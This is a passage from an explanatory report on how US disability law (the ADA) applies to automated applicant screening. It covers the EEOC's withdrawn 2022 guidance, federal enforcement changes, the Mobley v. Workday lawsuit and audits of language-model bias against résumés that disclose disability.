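# Disability accommodation and atypical candidates in automated applicant screening

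## How applicant screening works and what disability law asks of it

Automated applicant screening uses software to score, rank, filter or interview job applicants, either before a person considers them or in place of a person. Employers adopted it mainly to handle the volume of applications. Recruiters at some companies have tens of thousands of résumés to review, according to *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a paper proposing one such tool. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, found that 97% of applications never lead to a conversation (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026). A screening system usually involves a vendor, which builds or hosts the software, and an employer, which adjusts its settings and uses it to fill jobs.

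The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 is the main US law on how such a system may treat disabled applicants. Title I of the Act covers employment, including job applications, and has no exception for software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. Much of the trouble in this field arises because a screening system saves labour by putting every applicant through the same steps, while the ADA sometimes requires an employer to change a step for one person.

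Carol Dempsey, an invented applicant, illustrates the mismatch. She is a data analyst with nine years' experience and low vision, meaning sight loss that ordinary glasses do not correct. She uses screen magnification and, for long documents, a screen reader, which reads text aloud. In 2024 she stopped work for 14 months while her eye disease was treated, then returned to the same kind of job. Her résumé gives the dates of the gap but not the reason. The last line lists her volunteer work teaching spreadsheets at a low-vision association. She is applying to an insurance company with 6,000 employees for a job querying databases, building forecasts and explaining them to managers. She can do all of this with the screen magnification she already uses.

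### From application form to recruiter

Researchers divide the process in different ways. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has five stages: parsing, representation learning (turning text into numbers), scoring, short-listing and a final decision by a person. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, has eight, and notes that real systems often collapse several into one. An applicant to a large employer would typically meet something like this:

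| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Whether a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and eligibility questions | Typed answers and ticked boxes | A pass or an immediate rejection | Usually not |
| Résumé parsing | The résumé file | Separate fields for employers, dates, skills and degrees | Usually not |
| Scoring or ranking | Those fields and the job description | A score or a place in a list | A recruiter, often only at the top of the list |
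| Test | Answers, choices, response times | A score, often with a cutoff | Seldom below the cutoff |
| Recorded or AI-led interview | Speech, a transcript, sometimes video | Ratings and a summary | Sometimes, and sometimes only at the summary |
| Rejection or referral | The combined results | A rejection message or a place on the shortlist | For referrals, yes; for rejections, it depends on the employer |

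The application form could stop Dempsey before anyone assesses her. If a drop-down menu does not work with her screen reader, or the page times out while she is still magnifying it, she never submits an application, and the insurer has no record of rejecting her. Most eligibility questions ask about a degree or the right to work, but an employer can also ask whether the applicant has worked without a break for the past three years, and reject everyone who ticks "no".

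Every later step in screening depends on parsing. If a parser finds no entry for 14 months, it may record missing data or treat the job before the gap as the applicant's last. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that more automation leaves more room for such errors to cascade. The example system it sketches links each extracted claim to its source passage so that a reviewer can check the claim. Without that link, a recruiter who sees "experience: 7 years" has no reason to doubt it.

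The score then sets her position in the queue. A modest deduction for the gap may mean that no one reads her application, since a recruiter with 800 applicants and one morning to review them will probably not reach number 240. Recruiters also discount applications that look odd. In Greenhouse's survey, 34% of employers said they often screened out legitimate candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated. This is a risk for any atypical candidate, meaning someone whose history, documents or way of responding differs from what the system's builders expected.

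Suppose an applicant who uses high screen magnification takes a timed test in reading charts. She sees only a small part of each chart at once and has to pan across it, so her time includes the panning as well as the reasoning. In a recorded interview, she may sit close to the screen and look away from the camera. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes some vendors' products that analyse facial expressions and vocal characteristics as well as words. Such a system could mark her down for where she looks.

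Employers have a reason to add the AI interview. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists whom employers chose with the help of AI-interview information passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. Predictive accuracy improved most for junior candidates, whose résumés carry the least information. For someone like Dempsey, a good interview could make up for a résumé gap, provided that the interview measures her answers.

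At the last step of screening, it matters who has the authority to reject an applicant. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* distinguishes what a system can do from what an employer authorizes it to do, and found no work establishing that a system could safely make final employment decisions. Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter review AI-generated scores before advancing or rejecting anyone. This advice is sensible but limited, because a recruiter who sees only "chart test: 41" cannot tell that the applicant's use of a magnifier affected the score.

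### Three kinds of scoring

Behind the word "score" there can be three quite different sorts of program, and one product may combine them.

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down, such as rejecting anyone without a degree, adding five points for each listed keyword, or flagging any gap longer than six months. Fixed rules are crude but easy to check, because anyone with access to the settings can read them and work out how they will affect Dempsey.

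A model trained on past hires uses learned numerical weights instead of such a list. Its developers supply old applications and their outcomes (interview, offer, good performance review), and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make the model's outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. *AutoScreen-FW* gives support vector machines and random forests, two standard statistical methods, as examples. A new applicant's score is in effect an estimate of how someone with her features would have fared in the past. If the insurer's recruiters used to pass over people with employment gaps, the model will probably penalise gaps, even though nobody wrote that rule. If the company has employed few people with low vision, the data contain little information about how well they do the job.

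Many résumé matchers use trained models to convert the résumé and the job description into lists of numbers, then rank applicants by how close the two lists are. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* finds that variants of BERT, an early language model from Google, are commonly used for this and process roughly one résumé per second.

A general-purpose large language model can screen applicants without any hiring data from the employer. Someone writes a prompt with the job description, the résumé and an instruction, such as to rate the candidate from 0 to 100 and give reasons. How the model treats a 14-month gap depends on the text it was trained on and the wording of the prompt. If the prompt asks it to favour "steady career progression", Dempsey could lose her place even though the prompt never mentions disability. The insurer cannot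 look up the size of the penalty, so it would have to run test applications to measure it, and repeat them whenever the vendor switches to a new model.

### How widely employers use it

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely, mostly because the surveys count different things. SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. iHire (2025), a job-board company, surveyed 529 US employers and found that 25.9% used AI in recruitment, up from 14.7% a year earlier, but the most common use was writing job advertisements rather than screening applicants.

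Surveys of people closer to hiring give much higher numbers. ICIMS, a vendor, surveyed more than 400 US recruiting staff and found that 69% of companies used AI in some capacity, but only 18% used it broadly. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius. In that poll, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, with 35% using it to screen or rank applications, 23% for pre-screening interviews and 21% to create or score tests. Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States and four other countries, and 52% said they already used structured AI interviews, more than twice Resume Genius's figure for pre-screening interviews. Greenhouse's number deserves some caution because the company sells to companies that want such tools, though its poll is also more recent.

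Poll estimates of how often software rejects applicants with no person involved vary too widely to settle the question. In the Resume Genius poll, 19% of hiring managers said that AI screened out some candidates under rules people had set, and another 6% said that it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Together they make up a quarter of all the hiring managers, or about a third of those whose companies used AI. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* puts the share of employers whose AI rejects candidates before any human review at 65%. The polls also reveal little about the kind of scoring in use, because their questions are about tasks. The 19% is the closest figure to a count of fixed rules, and there is no comparable count for trained models or prompted language models.

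### What the ADA requires

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, Title I applies only to employers with 15 or more employees and their agents. Employers cannot avoid their duties through a contract, because discrimination includes taking part in a contractual arrangement that has the effect of discriminating against their own applicants. One question in the lawsuit against Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, is whether a vendor can also be liable.

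Title I protects a "qualified individual", someone who can perform the essential functions of the job with or without reasonable accommodation. Essential functions are the job's basic duties. The employer's judgement about what they are counts, and a written description it prepared before advertising the post is evidence. Dempsey's position here is strong because the insurer's description lists queries, forecasts and explanations, and doesn't mention unbroken employment or reading small print against the clock. Her low vision is a disability under the Act because it substantially limits seeing, which EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) includes among major life activities.

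Reasonable accommodation includes modified equipment, qualified readers and adjusted examinations. According to *29 CFR Part 1630*, Corada's web copy of the EEOC's regulations, it also includes changes to the application process that let a qualified applicant be considered. The employer must accommodate an applicant's "known" limitations unless it can demonstrate undue hardship, which means significant difficulty or expense in light of the cost, the employer's resources and the nature of its operations. An insurer with 6,000 employees would have trouble showing that an untimed chart test is an undue hardship. If the vendor's product has no untimed setting, one of the insurer's own analysts could give Dempsey a comparable exercise.

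The employer and the applicant settle on an accommodation through what lawyers call the interactive process, an informal exchange about the person's limitations and what would overcome them. According to the EEOC's explanation in Corada's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, an employer that receives a request must make a reasonable effort to find the appropriate accommodation, and the process applies equally to job applications. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act*, a training presentation, EEOC attorney Rennert (2023) describes the process as not legally required in itself; its purpose is to let employers decide based on facts rather than assumptions. She also warns that standardised questions make the employer less likely to learn anything helpful. A screening system consists largely of standardised questions, so a request submitted through another web form may never lead to the kind of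 conversation she describes.

An employer has to accommodate only the limitations it knows about, but the text of the rule against screening out has no such condition. Under the U.S. Code's *Discrimination* provisions, an employer may not choose staff by a test or other criterion that screens out, or tends to screen out, "an individual with a disability" or disabled people as a group, unless it shows that the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the Code's section on defences, the employer must also show that reasonable accommodation would not enable the person to perform as required. If the insurer's software rejects applicants with employment gaps of more than a year, it rejected Dempsey for a gap caused by her treatment, and the insurer would have to explain why analysing data requires uninterrupted employment. The section on defences also specifically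 allows criteria based on uncorrected vision only if the employer can justify them by the needs of the job.

Under a separate provision, when an applicant's disability impairs sensory, manual or speaking skills, the employer must choose and administer tests so that the results reflect the aptitude being tested and not the impairment. The only exception is for tests that purport to measure the impaired skill itself. An employer hiring proofreaders might invoke it for a test of visual acuity, but the insurer could not easily invoke it for a chart test that it bought to measure reasoning.

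Before making an offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is, and may not require a medical examination. It may ask whether she can perform job-related functions. So the insurer can ask Dempsey on the form whether she is able to write database queries, but not whether she has an eye condition. An AI interviewer that writes its own follow-up questions makes this rule harder to enforce. If it presses her about the 14 months, it may draw out her medical history with a question that nobody at the insurer wrote or approved. After an offer, the employer may require a medical examination if all entering employees must have one and the results are kept in separate, confidential files.

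### Why disability differs from race and sex

Treating every applicant identically can itself violate disability law, even though applying one job-related standard to everyone does much to prevent race and sex discrimination. In *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Disability Accommodation*, a cargo handler with a back injury asked to stay in a mailroom job that colleagues with more seniority were about to bid for. The Supreme Court rejected the airline's argument that the ADA guarantees only equal treatment and that an exception to a neutral rule would be a preference. The Court reasoned that an accommodation by definition treats someone differently, and that if neutral rules were always a defence, a rule about office assignments could deny a ground-floor office to a worker who needed one.

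The Court nonetheless held that the accommodation Barnett wanted, an exception to a seniority system, is ordinarily not reasonable, partly because other employees rely on seniority. It left him room to show special circumstances. It also approved a division of the burden of proof in which the worker shows that the accommodation seems reasonable on its face, and the employer must then show undue hardship in the particular case. The case concerned an existing employee and did not address hiring software. But applicants don't rely on a chart test's time limit the way employees rely on seniority over a career, so an employer would have trouble applying the Court's reasoning about seniority to the time limit.

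Another difference is that the screen-out rule refers to an "individual," while disparate impact claims, which allege that a neutral rule burdens one race or sex, usually rest on a comparison between groups. A common measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 60% of applicants with low vision and 60% of all other applicants pass the insurer's chart test, the impact ratio is 1, but Dempsey may still have a claim if the timer kept her from showing what she can do. For the same reason, an employer cannot simply reuse its paperwork from race and sex law. The EEOC pointed out in 2022 that the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain standards for validating tests under that law, do not apply to disability discrimination.

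Men and women can both sue for sex discrimination, but under the U.S. Code (2021) a person without a disability cannot bring an ADA claim for being discriminated against because they don't have one. If the insurer gives Dempsey an untimed test, a sighted applicant who had 20 minutes cannot use the ADA to demand the same.

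## Federal guidance, EEOC enforcement and the Workday lawsuit

On May 12, 2022, the EEOC and the Justice Department each published a document explaining how the ADA applies to hiring software. The EEOC has since deleted its document, and the Trump administration has turned federal agencies away from discrimination claims based on unequal outcomes. Applicants can still sue under the ADA, which neither step amended. The best-known lawsuit over screening software, *Mobley v. Workday*, now includes a claim that such software can penalize applicants for signs of past medical treatment.

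### What the agencies said in 2022

The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022) consists of 16 questions and answers. The agency issued it as technical assistance, which explains existing law and is not legally binding.

The EEOC describes three common ways an employer's use of software can violate the ADA. The employer may fail to provide a reasonable accommodation that an applicant needs to be rated fairly and accurately. It may rely on a tool that, intentionally or not, screens out a disabled person who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. Or it may use a tool that includes disability-related inquiries, or amounts to a medical examination, before making a job offer. A single product can lead to all three violations. An improper inquiry can break the law even if the applicant has no disability.

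In one of the EEOC's examples of screening out, which closely resembles Carol Dempsey's case, an employer programs a chatbot to reject everyone who mentions a significant gap in employment. If an applicant had stopped working to undergo treatment, the chatbot may have screened that person out because of a disability. The chatbot follows what the EEOC calls a "simple algorithm", so employers can face this problem even if their software contains no AI. The rejection may still be lawful if the applicant is not qualified or the employer can justify the rule.

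In other examples, the tool measures the wrong thing. Interview software that infers problem-solving ability from speech patterns will probably misjudge someone with a speech impediment. A blind applicant cannot score the required 90 percent on a memory test played as a video game, even if her memory is excellent. The EEOC adds that her score can be wrong even if the vendor has validated the game, meaning it has evidence that the game measures memory accurately for most people.

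A test can also be accurate and still screen out an applicant unlawfully. The EEOC gives the example of an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder who scores badly on ignoring distractions. The score may correctly predict trouble in an ordinary open office but not how she would work at a quiet desk or with noise-cancelling headphones, accommodations the employer might have to provide. The same problem applies broadly to models trained on past hires, who mostly worked under the employer's usual conditions. These models estimate how an applicant would do under those conditions, but the ADA also requires employers to consider how she would do with an accommodation.

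The EEOC was sceptical of vendors who call their tools "bias-free". These vendors typically mean that they have taken steps against race or sex discrimination, for instance by comparing average results across groups and adjusting the tool to narrow the differences. EEOC staff gave two reasons why such steps do not rule out disability discrimination. Each disability is unique, so one person can do badly even if other disabled people do well. And a developer that tests a tool on current employees generally cannot know which of them have disabilities.

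Under the EEOC's guidance, an applicant requests an accommodation by reporting that a medical condition may make a test difficult or lower her result. She does not have to mention the ADA. If she reports this to a vendor that administers and scores the test for the employer, and the vendor does nothing, the employer is likely responsible even if it never heard about the request. Suppose Dempsey writes to the test company's help desk that she cannot pan across the charts in the time allowed, and receives an automated reply about clearing her browser cache. In the EEOC's view, the insurer would probably be responsible for that response. The agency wrote "likely" and "in many cases" because the employer's responsibility depends on whether it authorised the vendor to act on its behalf.

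It therefore advised that employers could have the vendor forward every accommodation request promptly, or put a duty to accommodate into the contract. They could also train staff to recognise requests, including when someone who has already received a poor score asks for a different test, and tell applicants in plain language what the tool measures, how it does so and what might affect the rating. Before buying a tool, they could ask whether the vendor had checked for correlations between the measured traits and particular disabilities.

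The agency's most demanding suggestion was that employers measure necessary abilities directly rather than infer them from correlated characteristics. For a job that involves writing reports, for example, it said an employer should not rate applicants by how closely their personalities match those of its successful report writers. An employer that followed this suggestion would have to give up much résumé scoring by models trained on past hires. But the EEOC called these steps "promising practices", and ignoring them did not in itself violate the ADA.

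The Justice Department's companion document, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, was shorter and partly addressed state and local governments, where the department can enforce the ADA's hiring rules. It gave the example of a county that analyses applicants' faces and voices and so may screen out qualified people with autism or speech impairments. A city whose online interview program does not work with a blind applicant's screen reader must provide an accommodation. The department also advised employers to examine their hiring technology before using it and regularly afterwards.

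### What the government has withdrawn

The EEOC took its AI documents off its website in January 2025, shortly after President Trump returned to office. Copies survive, including one on the site of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The deletion did not change any legal duty, though applicants lost a convenient official explanation to send to HR departments. In the document, the EEOC had described its contents as principles already established in the statute, the regulations and earlier guidance. In March 2025 the Justice Department withdrew 11 other pieces of ADA guidance, mostly about the pandemic and about access to shops and hotels, but not its hiring document.

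On April 23, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). An executive order can tell federal agencies which cases to pursue, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop a private person from suing.

The EEOC put the order into practice in September 2025, when it instructed staff in a memo to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. A charge is the complaint that a worker or applicant must normally file with the agency before going to court. People whose charges were closed could still sue, but they lost the chance of a federal investigation. This is a serious loss in cases about screening software, because an investigator can demand the software's settings and results from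 the employer, while a rejected applicant usually has only the rejection email. Experts think there has been little litigation partly because many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

The administration then challenged the legal theory itself. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered a question from EEOC chair Andrea Lucas with *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, the 1964 law on employment discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin, is unconstitutional. It reasoned that employers who can be liable for unequal outcomes alone will make decisions based on race to avoid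 lawsuits, and that the government may not pressure them to do that.

The office severely narrowed disparate impact claims but did not reject them altogether. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. The person suing would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that produces less disparity and works equally well for the employer, including on cost. On this reading, statistics matter only as a sign that the employer probably discriminated on purpose.

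Lawyers on different sides of the argument agree about the opinion's limits. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, told its clients that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate impact liability under Title VII, though they should expect more challenges to the theory. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group critical of the administration's view, says the opinion affects only the executive agencies and courts must keep applying existing law. The opinion therefore changes what the EEOC is likely to do and gives employers' lawyers arguments to try in court.

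Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines, a set of test-validation standards, in 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel objected to the burden they impose, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of validation study. The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, the federal regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC had not announced a final rescission by early December. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines even after a final rule, as the EEOC acknowledges in a summary quoted in the National Law Review.

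### Whether the changes reach the ADA

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is about Title VII and does not mention the ADA. A footnote excludes the federal age discrimination law from its analysis because age is not a "suspect class" under the Constitution, meaning a trait that the government can almost never use to classify people. Disability is not a suspect class either. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to give intellectual disability that status. The office worried mainly that employers would treat people differently because of a protected trait. That worry makes little sense for the ADA, whose accommodation duty requires different treatment.

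An employer might still try to rely on part of the opinion, because both statutes use the words "business necessity" and the office read them very generously. But under the ADA the defence also depends on accommodation. If the insurer argued that its timed chart test is a sensible aptitude test, it would still have to explain why it could not have given Dempsey the test without the timer.

The executive order is worded more broadly than the opinion and could affect how the EEOC handles some disability cases. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the ADA in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), and the order's phrase "in all contexts" would seem to cover them. A refusal to accommodate is a separate kind of violation and requires no comparison between groups. It is less clear how the agency would treat a charge that a rule against employment gaps screened out one person. The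 statute protects "an individual" from such rules, but courts often discuss screening out as a form of disparate impact.

The government has therefore withdrawn guidance and enforcement effort, mostly on race and sex. The ADA's text, the EEOC's regulations under it, the duty to accommodate and the right to sue all remain. The planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines would not remove any disability rule, because they never covered disability. It might still hurt disabled applicants indirectly. If employers stop commissioning validation studies for race and sex cases, disabled applicants who challenge a test will have less evidence about what it measures.

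An applicant relying on these rights must file a charge within 180 days of the alleged violation, or 300 days if a state or local discrimination law also covers the employer. Dempsey could easily spend much of that time unaware that a rule about gaps had rejected her.

### The cases the EEOC has brought

The EEOC's best-known case about automated rejection concerned age discrimination, not disability. In 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the complaint, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them discovered the rule when she reapplied with a more recent birth date and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

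iTutorGroup was about as easy as such a case can be. The alleged rule used the protected trait openly, someone had written it down, and an applicant could expose it by changing a single field. A disabled applicant will seldom have that advantage, because forms do not usually ask about disability and a rule against gaps does not mention it. She could submit a second application without the gap, but a different result would show only that the gap mattered. She would still need to connect the gap to her disability.

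In April 2024 the agency also filed a brief in the Workday case as a friend of the court (an outsider with an interest in the legal question). It argued that federal discrimination law could apply to Workday even though Workday was not the employer doing the hiring. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency relied on the guidance that it later deleted.

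Enforcement of the duty to accommodate has held up much better than enforcement against disparate impact. The EEOC's lawsuits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 focused on accommodation under the ADA and on pregnancy and religious discrimination, according to Law360's *4 Takeaways As EEOC Wraps Up 2026 Fiscal Year*. This fits the administration's position, since an accommodation suit concerns how an employer responded when one person needed a change and does not depend on group statistics.

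In 2023 a federal jury in Nebraska found that the trucking company Werner Enterprises had broken the law by refusing to hire a deaf driver, and it awarded him $36 million in punitive damages. A statutory cap reduced his combined compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000. The case did not involve screening software, but the same duties would apply if an employer's software rejected a deaf applicant because she could not complete a spoken interview. Her case would be much stronger if she had a record of asking for a different format.

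### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He did not sue the employers, so the court had to decide whether anti-discrimination laws apply to a software vendor.

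Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, and in July 2024 she allowed the core of the revised case to proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers. According to the law firm Akin Gump, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Her reasoning relied heavily on how much of the decision the software allegedly makes, so a company that sells an employer a spreadsheet would not become the employer's agent merely because a recruiter sorts applicants with it.

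The EEOC's 2022 guidance explained when an employer is liable for its vendor's actions, while Judge Lin used the agent theory to consider when the vendor is liable too. If Judge Lin is right, Dempsey might be able to sue both the insurer and the company that scored her, and neither could defend itself just by blaming the other.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other people with the same complaint can choose to join. Workday's customers had different jobs to fill and may have used its recommendations differently. She nevertheless found the claims suitable for collective treatment at this early stage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Bloomberg Government reports that the applicants had in common the alleged use of one AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them. The standard at this stage is lenient. The case summary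 in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) describes it as based on plausibility, and the parties can contest collective treatment again once they have more evidence.

The Workday collective covers only age claims. A similar group of disabled applicants would be harder to assemble, because age is a matter of record, while each disabled applicant might have to show that she has a disability, that she could do the job she applied for, and that the software marked her down for something connected with the disability.

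Jill Hughes, one of three plaintiffs Mobley asked to add in November 2025, brought the claim that bears most directly on employment gaps. Her disability claim rests on asthma and on having survived cancer, according to Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers. Workday moved to dismiss parts of the new complaint. In such a motion, the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every stated fact were true, according to HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

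On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin dismissed Hughes's ADA claim but allowed Hughes to amend it. The judge also dismissed claims under California's employment discrimination law, again allowing amendment, because the plaintiffs had not connected the alleged discrimination to California. Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that the disparate impact claims went ahead. The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on March 27. It alleges that Workday's tools use data points such as interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment, according to HR Dive (2026).

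Meanwhile, the two sides were arguing over discovery, the stage at which each must hand over relevant evidence. A discovery order in May 2026 concerned Workday's bias tests, which could become important evidence for either side because Workday cites its testing as proof that the software is fair.

Judge Lin ruled on the rewritten complaint on June 22, 2026, and let Hughes's ADA claim proceed. The complaint's key passage alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up "proxy indicators of illness or health-related limitations", such as medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery (quoted at length in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). According to the complaint, the software can then screen people out for their apparent health rather than their qualifications.

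The ruling allowed Hughes to plead this theory. As Duane Morris points out, Workday argued in this motion only that Hughes had no permission to add the allegations, not that they were legally insufficient. Judge Lin held that the permission she had given in March covered them. She did not have to decide whether the allegations, if true, would be enough in law, and she did not find that Workday's software reads résumés in this way or that it discriminated against anyone. To win, Hughes will need evidence about what the software did with her own applications, and so far the public has seen only allegations.

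The plaintiffs also won on California law. Judge Lin accepted that the state's law could apply even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a suit against a company that asked job applicants intrusive medical questions on employers' behalf. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that such an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs' California claims against Workday concern race, sex and age, but the same state law covers disability, so disabled applicants may well use this part of the ruling in later suits.

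The plaintiffs lost on two other points. Maatman and colleagues report that Judge Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff. Both went beyond the changes she had authorised.

Workday denies all the allegations. In a statement to Reuters, carried by Claims Journal, it said that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". It also said that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

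Workday denies that its tools make decisions. That question is central to the agent theory, and the answer may differ between customers. A recruiter who reads every application still makes the decision, while one who never opens anything below the top 50 lets the software make much of it, whatever the contract says. Workday's point about protected traits is weaker as an answer to Hughes, because she claims that ordinary career information can reveal illness. Software that ignores disability as a category can still mark Dempsey down for her 14 months. The testing could be a good answer if it covered disability, but that is difficult because, as the EEOC observed in 2022, developers usually do not know who in their data is disabled.

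Workday also sought an early appeal on the age claim. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that on July 6, 2026, Judge Lin refused to let the company ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age law. She found that an appeal would not bring the litigation materially closer to an end because discovery was already under way and the plaintiffs had amended their complaint, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

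## What models do when a résumé or form reveals a disability

In the Workday case, Jill Hughes alleges that software inferred illness from ordinary career facts. But many applications mention a disability directly, and a scoring model can receive this information from the résumé or the application form.

Few applicants write on a résumé that they are disabled, but many indicate it indirectly by listing a scholarship for blind students or membership of a deaf professionals' association. Carol Dempsey's volunteer work at a low-vision association also suggests a disability. She could delete the line, but she would lose good evidence that she can explain numbers to people who do not work with them, which the insurer's job involves.

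Application forms often ask whether the applicant has a disability, and offer the answers "yes", "no" and "I do not want to answer". The ADA bans such questions before a job offer, except when employers collect voluntary answers for affirmative action. The answer should never reach the person or program scoring the applicant, but it could by accident, for example if the employer's software pastes the whole application record into a language model's prompt.

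Since 2024, four audits have examined how language models respond when a résumé or form reveals a disability. In each, researchers gave models invented or altered applications and recorded the output.

### Honours that lower a ranking

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. She had already passed a recruiter's first screen for the research job used in the test. The team added four items that mentioned a disability: a finalist's place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student association. Together these made up less than 7% of the document. The team made six versions of this longer CV, one each for blindness, deafness, autism, depression,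 cerebral palsy and simply "disability". GPT-4 ranked each version ten times against the CV without the four items.

The longer CV won 15 times out of 60, though it should have won every time because it contained everything in the shorter one plus some honours. The autism version never won, the deafness version won once and the blindness version won five times. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower the ranking, so the added length is unlikely to explain the result.

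This was a small experiment with one CV and one job, and GPT-4's rankings were inconsistent. When given two identical CVs, it ranked one above the other in three runs out of ten. After allowing for such errors, the researchers found a statistically significant penalty for autism, deafness, depression and cerebral palsy, but not for blindness or unspecified disability. GPT-4 is long out of date, but these differences show that an average across disabilities can be misleading, because a model could treat disabled applicants fairly well overall and still rank autistic applicants last every time.

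### Answering the question, or declining to

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested disclosure on an application form rather than in a résumé. They gave a model three candidates of the same name, gender and race, stated that all three had similar qualifications, and told it to select one. The candidates differed only in their answer to the form's disability question. The prompt included a definition of disability from job listings at Meta, Google and Amazon, whose examples include low vision and past cancer. The experiment covered 16 occupations and five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2, with about 102,000 samples.

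All five models most often chose the candidate who answered "no", and no occupation produced an even split. Declining to answer was not a safe alternative. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to the one who answered "yes", but the candidate who declined was GPT-4o-mini's least frequent choice.

The experiment is good evidence of the bias's direction but poor evidence of its size. The candidates differed only in their disability answer, so a fair model would have had to pick at random, and even a slight bias could decide almost every choice. The same bias might rarely change the result with real applicants, who also differ in skill and experience.

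### A penalty of about 6%

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) measured the size of the penalty by comparing candidates who also differed in qualifications. They built résumés from US labour statistics for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. Each résumé came in eight versions, with a short block near the top stating the candidate's gender and race and whether they reported a disability. A model was given a job's requirements and two résumés from different candidates, and had to choose one by answering "1" or "2". Each of 29 models made 70,800 such choices.

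The researchers express the result as a log discrimination ratio. Imagine two candidates who are alike except that one reports a disability. Divide the rate at which the model selects her by the rate at which it selects the other. If disability makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0. A penalty gives a negative logarithm and an advantage a positive one. Because the candidates in the experiment also differed in other ways, the researchers separated the influences with a regression:

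log (chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = disability + gender + race + qualifications + order on the page

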